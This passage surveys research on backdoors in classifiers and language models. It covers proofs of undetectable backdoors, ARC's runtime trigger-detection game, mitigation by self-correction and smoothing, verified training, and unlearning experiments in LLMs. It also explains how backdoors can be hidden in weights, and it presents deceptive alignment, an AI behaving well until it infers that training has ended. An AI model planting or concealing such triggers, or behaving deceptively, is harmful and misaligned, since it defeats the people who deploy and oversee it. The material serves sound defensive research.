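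They conjecture that, for some settings, no practical test can tell the two kinds of model apart reliably enough to be useful, even if the tester knows the direction and strength of the change. They reason that training itself produces strong directions, so a test that flags them would raise many false alarms. They do not know which settings these are. The conjecture applies only to defenders who have no clean version of the model and cannot train one.

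They suggest that a proof would have limited practical value, since existing defences already fail against their backdoor. But these failures only concern particular tools in particular configurations, and a better tool may succeed on the same models, as FeatureRE did with colour-filter triggers that an earlier scanner had missed. A valid proof protects an attacker against every detector that someone might build later, which experiments can't do.

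In *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*, Yan, Mo and colleagues note that detectors with high accuracy on standard benchmarks may not recognise backdoors in the wild. They tested this by varying how the backdoors were planted. A detector's success or failure on one set of backdoors is therefore little evidence of how it will perform on another.

### The dispute over the clean model

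Eggen and colleagues object that the theorem of Choudhary and colleagues compares the backdoored model with a noisy copy of the original classifier instead of the original itself. The copy's weights no longer follow a distribution that natural training would produce. A bank or hospital that receives a model wants to know whether it differs from an honestly trained one, and honest vendors don't normally add this noise.

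Choudhary and colleagues do not mention Eggen and colleagues, but they defend their choice by defining a clean model as one that does its intended task and has no trigger planted by an attacker. Any model that gives the same answers as a clean model on every input is then also clean, however its weights were produced. A sound detector would therefore have to classify the noisy copy as clean. If no efficient test can distinguish the copy from the backdoored model, any detector that catches the backdoor must also flag clean models.

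The experiments mostly support the claim that the noise leaves the model's behaviour unchanged. The original and the noisy copy gave the same answer on 97.2% to almost 100% of test pictures, their accuracies differed by at most 0.24 percentage points, and the triggers worked about equally often on both. Although the sufficient condition in the proof held for only 77% to 88% of pictures with the ConvNet, it is still reasonable to call the noisy copy clean.

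This answers whether the copy has a backdoor, but not whether a detector needs to clear the copy. A defender could test for the added noise and ignore the hidden signal. This test would flag the noisy copy and the backdoored model equally often, so its advantage under the definition of Choudhary and colleagues would be zero. But it would still catch the backdoor in practice if ordinary models passed the test.

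Nobody has shown that such a test exists. Trained weights already look partly random, so a little more randomness might be hard to notice. Choudhary and colleagues write that a detector's advantage against the noisy copy should be almost the same as against the original, because the two models give nearly the same outputs. This holds for detectors that use only a model's outputs, but a detector that examines the weights can give different results for two models even if their outputs always match. The published tests don't settle the matter, because the team ran the three detectors on the noisy copies but not on the untouched classifiers.

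The theorem would be more relevant if honest vendors routinely added such noise to their models. Similarly, the backdoor of Kalavasis and colleagues is undetectable only among models that honest vendors have obfuscated. Adding noise takes much less computation than obfuscation and has almost no effect on accuracy, so it is easier to imagine vendors doing it, but neither paper gives a reason why they would.

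Eggen and colleagues also object that the proof relies on ReLU, while many modern networks use smoother functions. This objection concerns whether the trigger's signal gets through several layers to the output. It doesn't affect the argument for undetectability, which depends only on the weights. In the tested ResNet-18 and Vision Transformer, the attack changed a single final layer, so the signal did not have to pass through a later ReLU.

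### Later work

A July 2026 paper by Bogdanov and colleagues appears to be the only later one that discusses both backdoors. They describe the two backdoors as complementary to their own work and aimed at more practical classifiers, but note that these backdoors rest on different assumptions and on computational or empirical notions of undetectability. Their own proof avoids the dispute over the clean model because it compares backdoored networks with honestly trained ones, but it holds only under strict conditions on the network.

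No independent team appears to have published a replication of either experiment by early December 2026. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, from September, tests the 2022 lattice-based construction rather than either of the backdoors from May.

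## Recognising a trigger when it arrives

The detectors in the May 2026 tests had to judge a whole model before anyone used it. A bank can instead accept a suspect model and check each application for the trigger as it arrives, so it doesn't have to search for the trigger in advance. Christiano and colleagues describe this task as a game and work out when the defender can win.

Searching for a trigger involves a difficulty that judging a single input avoids, because even a proposed trigger can be hard to check. If a patch is supposed to force a chosen answer whatever the rest of the picture shows, a single picture on which it fails disqualifies it. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) proves that deciding whether a network has such a patch is at least as hard as every problem in Σ₂ᴾ, a class that contains all of NP and that theorists believe to be larger. The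 proof concerns the hardest possible networks, so it doesn't contradict the successes of Neural Cleanse on ordinary ones.

### The moves of the game

The game has two players, an attacker and a defender, and a referee who makes the random choices. The models output 0 or 1 for every input and come from a class F that both players know, such as all decision trees up to a certain size. The attacker also knows the defender's method.

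1. The attacker chooses an original function f from F, and a distribution D, which determines how often each input occurs.
2. The referee draws an input x\* at random from D. This is the trigger.
3. The attacker sees x\* and chooses a backdoored function f\* from F.
4. The referee tosses a coin and gives the defender either f with a fresh random input from D, or f\* with the trigger x\*. The defender has to decide which pair it is.

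The attacker's choice in the third move must satisfy

Pr[f\*(x) ≠ f(x)] ≤ ε and f\*(x\*) ≠ f(x\*),

where x is a random input from D. The backdoor must change the answer on the trigger, but may change the answers on no more than a share ε of ordinary inputs. If the attacker breaks this rule, the defender wins.

The defender has white-box access, knows ε and can draw further inputs from D. A class is ε-defendable with confidence 1 − δ if some method wins with probability at least 1 − δ against every attacker. A confidence of one half is no better than guessing.

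The trigger comes from the same distribution as ordinary inputs, so the defender learns nothing from the input alone about whether it is the trigger. In this respect the defender's task is harder than the bank's, because a doctored application contains digits that Snoogle put there.

### Why the trigger must be random

Christiano and his co-authors wrote the paper at the Alignment Research Center (ARC). ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* explains that if attackers could pick their own triggers, the defender could generally do no better than guess. An attacker would take two functions that agree on most inputs and use an input on which they disagree as the trigger. Either function could equally well be the original.

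A random trigger is still not enough if the attacker sees it before choosing f. Christiano and colleagues show this with functions that return 1 on exactly one input and 0 on all others. Suppose each input has 20 bits, which allows about a million such functions, and all inputs are equally likely under D.

An attacker who knows x\* in advance can make the original a safe that opens for x\*, and the backdoored version a safe that opens for some other random combination. The rules allow this because the two safes differ on only two combinations, one of which is x\*. The attacker has then removed an existing backdoor instead of adding one. Whichever way the coin lands, the defender receives a random safe and an unrelated random combination. The two cases look exactly alike, so the defender can't tell them apart even with unlimited computing power.

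If the attacker has to choose f first, the defender wins easily. The trigger almost certainly won't open the original safe, so to change the answer on x\*, the attacker must deliver the one safe that x\* opens. The defender then receives a safe together with its own combination, which would happen by chance only about once in a million games.

### How flexible the class is

For a defender with unlimited computing power, the best possible confidence is

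max(½, 1 − c · d · ε),

where c stands for a constant factor and d is the VC dimension of the class, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis. Christiano and colleagues prove that the defender can always reach 1 − 15dε, and that no defender can exceed 1 − ½(d − 1)ε, unless these values fall below one half.

The VC dimension of a class of functions is the size of the largest set of inputs to which those functions can give every possible combination of answers. Suppose a bank approves all loans up to some limit. For a single application, either answer is possible, depending on the limit. For applications of £5,000 and £10,000, no limit approves the larger loan and refuses the smaller. The class of such rules therefore has VC dimension 1. If the bank can set a minimum as well as a maximum, two applications can receive any combination of answers. With three loans of different sizes,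 no rule approves the smallest and largest while refusing the middle one, so the VC dimension is 2. According to ARC, the VC dimension for neural networks is similar to the number of parameters.

A flexible class of functions helps the attacker because the labels of some inputs may reveal nothing about the labels of others. If the original function randomly labels d inputs that the class can label in every possible way, reversing one label produces another random labelling, so the defender cannot recognise the change. But the rule limits the attacker to inputs that each occur with probability at most ε, so the trigger is one of these d inputs with a probability of only about dε. Otherwise, the attacker cannot make any change that the rule permits.

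### Prediction by majority vote

A defender who doesn't have the original function can try to predict its answer to an input, and reject the input if the suspect model answers differently. The defender draws other inputs from D, labels them by running the suspect model, and infers the answer to the new input from these examples. Given m − 1 correctly labelled examples, a method that Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth published in 1994 makes a wrong prediction with probability at most d/m.

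A larger sample makes the prediction more accurate but is also more likely to include an input whose answer the backdoor has changed. Christiano and colleagues therefore keep each sample small enough that the chance of including such an input is at most one in five. The defender makes many predictions, each from a fresh sample, and rejects the input if more than half disagree with the model's answer.

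Suppose the class has VC dimension 100 and the backdoor changes one answer in a million. Each prediction then uses 200,000 examples. The prediction method itself errs with a probability of at most 100/200,001, or about 0.05%. With 2,000 votes, the defender needs 400 million examples in total, and about 400 of them may have altered answers. These would affect about 360 votes, far fewer than the 1,000 needed to change the result. The proof allows for up to a quarter of the votes to be affected in this way, and the chance of exceeding that is at most

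e^(−2000/200) ≈ 0.005%.

The defender wrongly rejects at most 0.1% of ordinary inputs and misses at most about 0.2% of triggers, on average. Since the coin makes both cases equally likely, the defender wins at least 99.85% of the time. The following table gives the limits for other values of ε, again with VC dimension 100.

| Share of answers changed | Confidence the vote guarantees | Upper limit for any defender |
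|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 50% | 50.5% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 50% | 95% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 85% | 99.5% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 99.85% | 99.995% |

The defence is weak against backdoors that change many answers, but ordinary accuracy tests are more likely to expose those.

These percentages assume that half of all inputs are triggers. A bank would expect very few triggers, so most of its alarms would be false. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, a million honest applications would set off 1,000 alarms. Loan officers could review that many, but an automated service with billions of users would have far more to review.

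The defender can also avoid retraining. In an alternative method, the defender draws a single function h from the neighbourhood of the suspect function f′ and rejects the input if h and f′ answer it differently. The probability of drawing h is proportional to

P(h) · exp(−m · |h − f′|),

where P(h) is a weight fixed in advance, |h − f′| is the share of inputs on which the two functions disagree, and m determines how close h is likely to be. The original and backdoored functions are so similar that they have nearly the same neighbours. The defender therefore gets much the same prediction from either, even on the trigger. The guarantee is weaker only by a logarithmic factor. Christiano and colleagues consider this approach more promising for real models, because a defender might approximate it by slightly varying a network's weights.

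### Defenders with limited time

The Haussler–Littlestone–Warmuth method takes exponential time, so it is practical only for tiny problems. Christiano and colleagues call a class efficiently defendable if a defender can reach any desired confidence 1 − δ in time polynomial in the input length n and in 1/δ. This need only hold when the fraction of answers the attacker changes is less than 1 divided by some polynomial in n and 1/δ.

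Any class of functions that can be learned efficiently is also efficiently defendable. Learning here has its standard meaning of "probably approximately correct" (PAC) learning. Given enough random labelled examples of any function in the class, an efficient algorithm must very probably produce a rule with a low error rate. The defender can use this algorithm to make the predictions and take a majority vote as before.

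However, some classes are easy to defend but impossible to learn efficiently. One example is a class of 2^n functions, where a separate coin toss sets each function's answer to each input and a public table records the results. Any two functions disagree on about half of all inputs, so the attacker can never find a legal f\*, and the defender wins by accepting everything. But an efficient learner has almost no chance of producing a rule that is right much more than half the time.

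In this example the defender wins only because the rules give the attacker no way to plant a backdoor. Christiano and colleagues therefore give a second version in which each function may have one exception, an input whose answer is listed separately in the function's description. The attacker can now plant a backdoor by making x\* the exception. The defender reads the function's description and checks whether the incoming input is the exception. The example is still artificial, and the proof relies on the public table of coin tosses, though Christiano and colleagues conjecture that one-way functions could replace the table.

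### One changed answer in an obfuscated circuit

No efficient defence works for all Boolean circuits of polynomial size if one-way functions and secure indistinguishability obfuscation exist. Christiano and colleagues prove this with a backdoor that changes a circuit's output on just one of its 2^n possible inputs. A defender with unlimited time would almost always recognise the trigger, but an efficient one can do only negligibly better than guessing.

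The proof uses a pseudorandom function, which uses a secret key to assign an output to every input. Anyone with the key can calculate the outputs, but they look random to everyone else. In a puncturable pseudorandom function, the key's owner can also make a punctured key, which gives every output except the one for a chosen input. That output still looks random to someone who has the punctured key.

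The usual construction is a tree of seeds. The key is the seed at the root, and a pseudorandom generator stretches each seed into two new ones, for the branches labelled 0 and 1. The bits of an input determine which branches to follow, and the seed at the end determines the answer. For three-bit inputs, the owner can puncture the key at 011 by handing over only the seeds at 1, 00 and 010. The seed at 1 gives the answers to the four inputs that start with 1, the seed at 00 gives the answers to 000 and 001, and the seed at 010 gives the answer to 010. Nobody can efficiently compute the missing answer from these seeds. For inputs of n bits, the punctured key consists of n seeds.

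The attacker's original function is an obfuscated circuit that computes the pseudorandom function with its full key. The proof compares four pairs, each consisting of a circuit and an input.

1. The original circuit with an ordinary random input.
2. The original circuit with x\*.
3. An obfuscated circuit with the key punctured at x\* and the correct answer for x\* written in, together with x\*.
4. The same as the third pair, but with the opposite answer written in.

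The first two pairs have the same distribution because x\* is itself a random input. The circuits in the second and third pairs give the same answer to every input, so the obfuscation hides the difference between them. The last step changes the written-in answer to its opposite, but the correct answer looks like a coin toss to anyone with only the punctured key, so the opposite looks just as plausible. An efficient defender who could distinguish the first pair from the last would therefore break either the obfuscator or the pseudorandom function, as in the chain of models that Kalavasis and colleagues use.

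In one respect, this attack is stronger than the one by Kalavasis and colleagues, because the defender has the trigger and still can't recognise it. However, the attacker chose an original function whose answers look random, and such a function would be useless for deciding on loans. The theorem rules out an efficient defence that works for every circuit, but it doesn't show that a trigger can be hidden this way in a classifier that has learned something useful.

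A defender with the full key could calculate the original answer for any input and compare it with the circuit's answer. Hilton (2024), in *Backdoors as an Analogy for Deceptive Alignment*, calls this a "silver lining" because it suggests that a defender who can see how a model was made may succeed even when the finished model alone isn't enough.

### Counting questions in a decision tree

A decision tree reaches its answer through a series of yes-or-no tests on the input, where each result determines the next test. If all inputs are equally likely, a defender can recognise a trigger by counting the tests the tree runs on it. This takes no longer than running the tree once and needs no examples.

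The method works because a backdoor that changes very few answers has to single out very few inputs, which takes many questions. Each new question about a random input halves the share of inputs that would have given the same replies. After k questions, this share is 2^(−k). Now consider all inputs that give the same replies as x\* to every question that either the original or the backdoored tree asks about x\*. The two trees disagree on all of these inputs, so their share can't exceed ε. If the original tree asks k questions about x\* and the backdoored tree asks k\*, then

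2^(−(k + k\*)) ≤ ε.

The two trees together must therefore apply many tests. The original tree seldom applies many to a random input, because it has a limited number of leaves and a random input rarely reaches a deep one.

Suppose the trees have at most 1,000 endpoints, the defender wants 99% confidence, and the backdoor changes fewer than one answer in 10 billion. The defender rejects any input that leads to 17 or more questions. The probability that a random input does so in the original tree is at most 1,000 × 2^(−17), or about 0.8%. In all other cases, the trigger leads to at most 16 questions in the original tree. Since it must lead to at least 34 across the two trees, it leads to at least 18 in the backdoored tree, and the defender rejects it.

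The proof assumes that the inputs are uniformly distributed. In real loan applications, income, address and requested amount are related, so a common type of applicant may well have to answer many questions. Christiano and colleagues suspect that similar methods work for other functions that are constant over large regions, perhaps even when the inputs are not uniform, but they haven't proved it.

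Christiano and colleagues call this kind of defence mechanistic because it uses the way the model arrives at its answer, whereas the majority vote uses only the model's answers to other inputs. The defence is hard to extend even to formulas made of AND and OR operations. Checking for operations that receive a combination of values they would rarely receive from random inputs can miss a backdoor. Thomas Read found a formula with a backdoor on a single input in which every operation receives every combination from at least one eighth of random inputs, so the defender would see nothing unusual on the trigger. Rewriting the formula first might expose the backdoor. Christiano and colleagues left open whether formulas of polynomial size are efficiently defendable.

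### The assumptions behind the guarantees

The guarantee for the majority vote covers only triggers that the referee draws from the same distribution as ordinary inputs, but a real attacker chooses the trigger. Snoogle's triggers contain a signature and would almost never occur in a random sample of applications, so the guarantee doesn't apply to them. Even without the guarantee, models that the bank trained on ordinary applications would probably still predict the original answer for a doctored one, since only a few digits differ.

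The defender also needs samples from the distribution of ordinary inputs. A bank has its past applications, but these become less representative when it enters a new market or the economy changes. An honest application of an unfamiliar kind could then cause a false alarm. The operator of a general chatbot would find it even harder to obtain a representative sample, because users' prompts vary so much.

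Christiano and colleagues consider runtime detection sufficient when the attacker gets only one attempt to modify the model and the defender acts afterwards. The guarantee doesn't cover an attacker who can see which inputs the defender rejects and then send an altered model as an update, or one who can tamper with the detector.

The defence would also need many examples for large models. The bounds in the proof require roughly 300 examples per unit of VC dimension for each vote to reach about 99% confidence. If a network with a billion parameters has a VC dimension of about a billion, each vote needs roughly 300 billion examples. Learning often works with far fewer examples than such bounds require, and ARC expects the defence to as well. Even so, the defender would have to train many new models to judge one suspicious input.

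### The analogy with deceptive alignment

ARC studied the game because it was interested in deceptive alignment, the possibility that an AI system behaves well during training only because it recognises that it is in training. In the analogy, the original function is a system that always cooperates, and the backdoored function is one that cooperates until it sees signs that training is over, which are the trigger. The analogy treats the training process as the attacker, since no outsider plants this backdoor.

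ARC doubts that the majority vote would work against deceptive alignment, even though ε should be small enough for an unlimited defender to win. If a deceptive system misbehaved often enough during training to make ε large compared with 1/d, further training would probably correct it. But the trigger is not drawn at random, because it depends on the system's own reasoning about its situation. And if ordinary training produced one deceptive system, the new models that the defender trains may be deceptive too.

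Christiano and colleagues are more hopeful about mechanistic defences. A detector that recognised the mechanism a system uses to conclude that it is no longer in training would not depend on retraining. But one of the very few examples of a mechanistic defence is for decision trees, which are far simpler than neural networks.

The theorem about obfuscated circuits is only indirectly relevant to trained networks, since ordinary training is unlikely to produce a punctured key. But trained networks are hard to understand, which might conceal a trigger in a similar way. Developers have an advantage over the defender in the game because they can observe the whole training process. ARC proposed studying versions of the game in which the defender sees a record of the attacker's computation, or in which the attacker must learn the original function from data.

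By June 2026, observing training had become central to ARC's plans. In an overview of the agenda, one of its researchers explains that if someone can obfuscate a network's weights, analysing the finished network is hopeless in the worst case, so ARC wants to record each structure as training adds it. The researcher describes mechanistic anomaly detection, the more general task of noticing when a model produces a good-looking answer for the wrong reasons, as "mostly on the back burner", and adds that nobody has yet turned the hope behind it into a well-defined mathematical conjecture.

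Christiano, who returned to lead ARC in 2026, gives it about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. In *Returning to ARC*, he explains that the plan relies on finding explanations of a network's behaviour automatically, and that explaining a behaviour must not be much harder than training a network to produce it. He thinks this is less likely than not, but that success would greatly reduce the risk of losing control of AI systems.

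### Runtime detection in practice

A recent method for real networks resembles the idea of sampling functions close to the suspect one. Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, assume that the defender has the weights and a small set of trusted inputs, but no training data. The defender makes many slightly altered copies of the network and records how well each copy reproduces the expected answers to the trusted inputs, and how well it reproduces the suspect network's own answer to the new input. If the network processes the new input in the same way as some of the trusted ones, the same alterations should damage both. The score is the average correlation

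corr(ℓ(z; w), ℓ(x, ŷ; w)),

where w are the altered weights, z is a trusted input with its label, x is the new input, ŷ is the original network's answer to it, and ℓ is the loss. A low correlation suggests a trigger. Keenan and colleagues argue that a backdoor must rely on changes to the weights that barely affect ordinary inputs, since it would otherwise reduce the network's accuracy.

Across seven backdoor attacks and four image datasets, the method scored 0.93 on average, compared with 0.83 for the next best method. The scale has a maximum of 1, rewards stopping the attack and penalises lost accuracy. On language models, the method rated a randomly chosen triggered input as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one at least 98% of the time. It did so even when attackers had trained the models to make their internal activity on triggers look normal, training that defeated detectors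 that examine this activity directly.

These are strong results for backdoors that networks learn in training, but they don't show how well the method would work against a signature check that an attacker writes into the weights. The theorem about circuits also implies that, if its cryptographic assumptions hold, no efficient method can work on every possible model.

Theoretical work on adversarial examples gives a further reason to reserve some computing power for when an input arrives. In *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2025) compare a defender who publishes a fixed model with one who can also compute after seeing the attacker's inputs. Under several strong cryptographic assumptions, they construct a task in which only the second defender can succeed. If training takes S steps, the second defender needs only about √S more per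 batch of inputs, ignoring factors that depend on the input length, or about a million steps for S = 10^12. A defender with the same training budget who relies on the fixed model alone cannot withstand even considerably weaker attackers.

The task is artificial and allows many valid answers to each question. For ordinary classification, Gluch and colleagues instead prove that if one side has at least roughly the square of the other's computing power, either some fixed model resists every attack or a single attack fools every defender. Their attackers look for weaknesses in an honestly trained model, so neither result settles whether extra work at runtime would expose a planted backdoor.

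## Disabling a backdoor without finding its trigger

A bank that cannot tell whether a model has a backdoor, or whether an application contains a trigger, can still try to get answers unaffected by any backdoor. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser et al., 2024) proves that this is possible for some simple tasks, even if the backdoor is cryptographically undetectable. It compares the defence to washing hands, which removes germs that nobody can see and does no harm if there are none.

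The proofs' only assumption about the suspect model is that it is accurate on ordinary inputs, which the bank can test. They also assume that the task's correct answers follow a simple pattern, which the attacker cannot change. The attacker may choose any input as the trigger, whereas the trigger is random in the runtime detection game of Christiano and colleagues.

### Correcting a faulty program

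The method comes from research in the 1980s on programs that usually give the right answer. Suppose a program adds and subtracts numbers, keeping only the last two digits of each result, and is wrong for 15% of inputs, scattered at random. To add 38 and 47, the user picks a random number, say 71, and runs the program three times:

- 38 + 71 = 09
- 47 − 71 = 76
- 09 + 76 = 85.

The random number cancels out and leaves the correct sum. The user never enters 38 + 47, so it doesn't matter whether the program gets that sum wrong. The chance that at least one of the three steps fails is at most 45%. The user can make an error very unlikely by repeating the calculation with new random numbers and taking the most common answer.

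A backdoored model is right on most inputs, because otherwise the bank would reject it. The defence therefore queries the model on random inputs and works out the answer it needs from the results.

Goldwasser and colleagues distinguish two ways to disable a backdoor without finding its trigger. A global mitigator produces a clean model. A local mitigator takes one input and produces only the answer a clean model would give, which can require much less computation. Both are useful only if they take less work than training a new model, since otherwise the model's owner could simply replace the suspect one.

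The security definition compares the mitigator's output with a clean model that the bank would trust. Let G be the distribution of models that the mitigator produces, and G_ideal a distribution of clean models that depends only on the task. The mitigator is secure if

distance(G, G_ideal) ≤ μ(s)

for every suspect model with an error rate of at most ε₀. Here μ(s) is negligible in a security parameter s, which the bank can increase by doing more work. The mitigated model must also be accurate. Whether the vendor was honest or not, the bank therefore ends up with practically the same model. The global method achieves this for total variation distance, so even a tester with unlimited computing power could not tell from the clean model which vendor had supplied the original.

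### Producing a clean model

The global method works for certain rules based on yes-or-no facts. Suppose a bank approves homeowners if they have savings, and other applicants if they have a guarantor. Write +1 for yes and −1 for no, and let x₁, x₂ and x₃ stand for the home, the savings and the guarantor. The rule is then

½x₂ + ½x₃ + ½x₁x₂ − ½x₁x₃.

The sum reduces to x₂ for a homeowner, whose x₁ is 1, and to x₃ for anyone else. Any function of yes-or-no facts can be written as a weighted sum of products of those facts. The method requires a function whose weights are each either zero or at least τ in size, which Goldwasser and colleagues call Fourier-heavy. In this example, τ is ½.

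The mitigator works in three steps.

1. It queries the suspect model on chosen inputs and uses a standard procedure, the Goldreich–Levin algorithm, to list the products with large weights.
2. It discards the suspect model and estimates each weight from fresh, correctly labelled applications, by averaging the label times the product.
3. It adds up the weighted products. The sign of the total is the clean model's answer.

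An attacker who changes a share ε of the answers changes each weight by at most 2ε. In this example, the theorem allows an error rate of up to (τ/12)², or one in 576. Changing that many answers moves a weight by less than 0.004, far too little to remove a product with weight ½ from the list or add a new one. The list is therefore the same for every sufficiently accurate model, and the weights come from the bank's own data, so the attacker has no influence on the result.

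The suspect model helps because finding the list from data alone can be very slow. With 64 facts there are 2^64 possible products. For decision trees whose depth is the logarithm of the number of facts, researchers conjecture that no polynomial-time algorithm can learn the rule from random examples. The mitigator runs in polynomial time because it can use the suspect model, but it needs that model to be extremely accurate. For 64 facts and a tree of depth six, τ can be as small as 1/32, and the suspect model can then be wrong on at most about one input in 147,000. The theorem also assumes that all combinations of facts are equally common, which they are not in real loan applications.

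### Producing one answer for a linear function

A hypothetical model that sets credit limits illustrates the local method. The correct limit, in thousands of pounds, is 2a + b + 1, where a measures income and b measures savings, each on a scale from 0 to 10. An applicant with a = 4 and b = 3 should get a limit of 12, but a backdoor makes the model return 50.

The local mitigator doesn't query the model on (4, 3). It picks a random point x, draws a line from the applicant's point through x, and picks a second point x′ on the same line. A linear function changes at a constant rate along any line, so the mitigator can extrapolate from the model's answers f(x) and f(x′) to the applicant:

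y\* = (t′ · f(x) − t · f(x′)) / (t′ − t),

where t and t′ are the distances of x and x′ from the applicant. It repeats this for several lines and takes the median. In the third line below, the model's answer at (7, 6) should be 21, but the attacker has changed it to 40.

| First point | Model's answer | Second point | Model's answer | Extrapolated limit at (4, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (6, 4) | 17 | (8, 5) | 22 | 12 |
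| (3, 5) | 12 | (2, 7) | 12 | 12 |
| (5, 4) | 15 | (7, 6) | 40 | 2.5 |

The median is 12, the correct limit. The mitigator doesn't need to know the rule or have any labelled examples, and the number of queries doesn't increase with the number of inputs. Learning a linear rule from scratch takes at least on the order of n examples for n inputs.

The second point is the hard part of the method. Each point, taken by itself, must be equally likely to fall anywhere in the space of possible applications. Suppose there are 100 inputs, the possible applications form a ball, and the applicant is at its centre. If the mitigator chose the second point uniformly along the line, it would fall in the inner half of the line 50% of the time. A uniformly random point in the ball is that close to the centre with probability only 2^(−100). An attacker could corrupt the whole inner region without noticeably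 reducing the model's accuracy, and so corrupt half of these queries. The mitigator therefore has to choose the distance r, as a fraction of the line's length, with probability density

n · r^(n−1),

which strongly favours points near the far end.

This makes the method less precise. Both points are usually far from the applicant and close to each other, so small errors in the model's answers become large errors after extrapolation. The theorem guarantees an answer within δ of the correct one if the model is accurate to within δ/(20n) on most inputs, where n is the number of variables in each input. With 100 variables, if the model is usually accurate to within £1, the answer is only guaranteed to be within £2,000 of the correct one. The attacker can also choose where in this range the answer falls, which could matter to an applicant who needs slightly more credit.

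Goldwasser and colleagues improve on this by using some correctly labelled examples, in which any noise must not come from the attacker. The mitigator can compare the model's answers with the labels to estimate the systematic error the attacker introduced, then subtract it. The average answer is then exactly right for every applicant, although the attacker can still make individual answers vary more. With n inputs, the error grows by a factor of about n^(9/10) instead of n, ignoring constants. For 100 inputs, that is about 63 instead of 100.

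The same approach works for polynomials, which allow curved relationships. For a polynomial of degree d, the mitigator needs d + 1 points on each line, and the error can grow by a factor of about (nd²)^d. For 100 inputs and degree 2, this factor is 160,000, again ignoring constants. Goldwasser and colleagues show that some such growth is unavoidable in a closely related setting.

No mitigator can work for every task. If the correct answer to each input were an independent coin toss, the model's answers to other inputs would reveal nothing about the answer to this one. The paper proves that mitigation would then save essentially no work compared with learning from examples. It presents its results as preliminary evidence that the approach could eventually help with real models. It does not apply the approach to image classifiers or language models, whose tasks have no known description as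 simple as a linear rule.

### Averaging over nearby inputs

Randomised smoothing is easier to apply to existing classifiers. The defender adds different random noise to many copies of an input, runs the model on all of them and combines the answers. For a classifier h with answers +1 and −1, the smoothed answer is

g(x) = sign(E[h(x + η)]),

where η is the noise and E is the average over it. Researchers had developed smoothing as a defence against adversarial examples, and in 2022 Goldwasser and colleagues analysed it as a way to neutralise backdoors.

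Suppose a backdoor approves any loan application whose requested amount ends in 37. The bank could run the model on many copies of each application, adding a random whole number of pounds between −50 and 49 to the amount in each copy, and take the majority decision. Only about one copy in 100 would end in 37, so the other copies would determine the result. Random changes disrupt signature triggers at least as easily.

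The bank has to know roughly how large a change the trigger makes. If the backdoor depends on the thousands digit instead, the noise must cover thousands of pounds, and the model's decision on a £10,000 request will depend partly on how it would classify requests for £5,000 or £15,000. More noise makes the classifier less accurate on honest applications, and in the extreme case, the noise needed to neutralise the backdoor would make the classifier useless. Goldwasser and colleagues also warn that an attacker who knows the size or type of noise can prepare a trigger that survives it.

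The key to the lattice-based backdoor in random Fourier features reverses the answer to almost every input, including the noisy copies that smoothing averages over. If 80% of the noisy copies of an honest application lead to refusal, about 80% of the noisy copies of the doctored application lead to approval, so smoothing preserves the backdoor. Noise much larger than the key would make the two applications hard to tell apart, but the copies of each would then split about evenly between approval and refusal, and the average would be useless to the bank.

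In 2024, Goldwasser and colleagues added the more general objection that an attacker can corrupt the answers to all inputs near a chosen one, for instance by approving every application that closely resembles a favoured customer's. Random test applications almost never fall in this region, so the model's measured accuracy hardly changes. But all the noisy copies of the favoured application fall in it, so the smoothed answer is also corrupt. The local mitigator for linear functions avoids this problem because it spreads its queries over the whole range of applications.

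### Certifying the random numbers

A bank can also try to prevent the backdoor during training. Cryptographers have designed proofs that let a customer check a long computation with much less work than repeating it. A vendor could use one to prove that it ran the agreed training program on the agreed data. The proof would rule out an added signature check, since the agreed program doesn't contain one, but not the white-box backdoors of 2022, which depend only on tampered random numbers.

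Verified training therefore has to cover the random numbers as well. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest three ways to do this:

- the bank supplies the random numbers as part of the input
- the vendor proves that it drew them correctly
- several servers, at least one of them honest, generate them together.

The servers could use a coin-flipping protocol. Each server chooses a string of bits and commits to it, which fixes the string without revealing it. Once all the servers have committed, they reveal their strings and combine them, writing 0 where two bits agree and 1 where they differ. For example, 0110 and 1011 give 1101. If one server chose its string at random, the result is random too, because the others had to commit before they saw that string. The same precaution should stop the backdoor of Bogdanov and colleagues, whose key also lies in the random weights.

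Producing such a proof takes the vendor considerably more work than training alone. The proof also helps only if the vendor supplies nothing but computing power. Many customers pay for expertise too, and let the vendor choose the data and the training method. If Snoogle chose poisoned data, a valid proof would show only that it trained the model on them. Goldwasser and colleagues consider this case much harder and leave it to future work.

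### Unlearning one trigger to remove others

*Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored* presents a 2026 benchmark in which no technique reliably revealed a language model's backdoor. A way to remove backdoors without finding them would therefore be especially useful for these models. Several research teams tested such methods in 2026, and most of the methods rely on the possibility that different backdoors in a model share some internal mechanisms.

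Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, used six models of 1 to 8 billion parameters from three families. Each model had up to eight backdoors: two switched the output to French or German, two made its tone positive or negative, two changed it to upper or lower case, and two produced a fixed sentence, "MY NAME IS BOB" or "MY NAME IS ALICE". Every trigger was a sequence of three unusual words.

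The team then trained each model to ignore one trigger at a time. They inserted the trigger into 1% of the training texts but left the normal continuation in place. This took only 20 training steps, or about 84 million tokens. As a control, they trained on the same kind of text without triggers, which left all the backdoors intact.

Removing one backdoor often removed others. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, unlearning the German trigger or either of the triggers that changed the case also disabled the French one. Unlearning the "BOB" trigger had almost no effect on the French one. The two fixed sentences were the most resistant and still appeared nearly every time after the team removed a backdoor of another kind.

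To explain the differences, Bouger and colleagues measured how much each removal changed the activity of every component in the model when it processed a given trigger. If dᵢ(ℓ) is the average change that removal i makes to component ℓ, the distance between two removals is

Σ |dᵢ(ℓ) − dⱼ(ℓ)|,

summed over all components. A backdoor usually stopped working once another removal had come close enough, by this measure, to the changes that removing it directly would make. In the Llama and Qwen models, the rank correlation between this distance and the remaining success of the attack was between 0.88 and 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match.

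The effect also held across stages of training. Lasnier and colleagues had studied the French and German triggers that the two Gaperon models learned in their original training. Bouger and colleagues later added other backdoors to these models. In the larger model, removing the added lower-case backdoor also weakened the language triggers. A defender may therefore not need to know when the attacker planted a backdoor.

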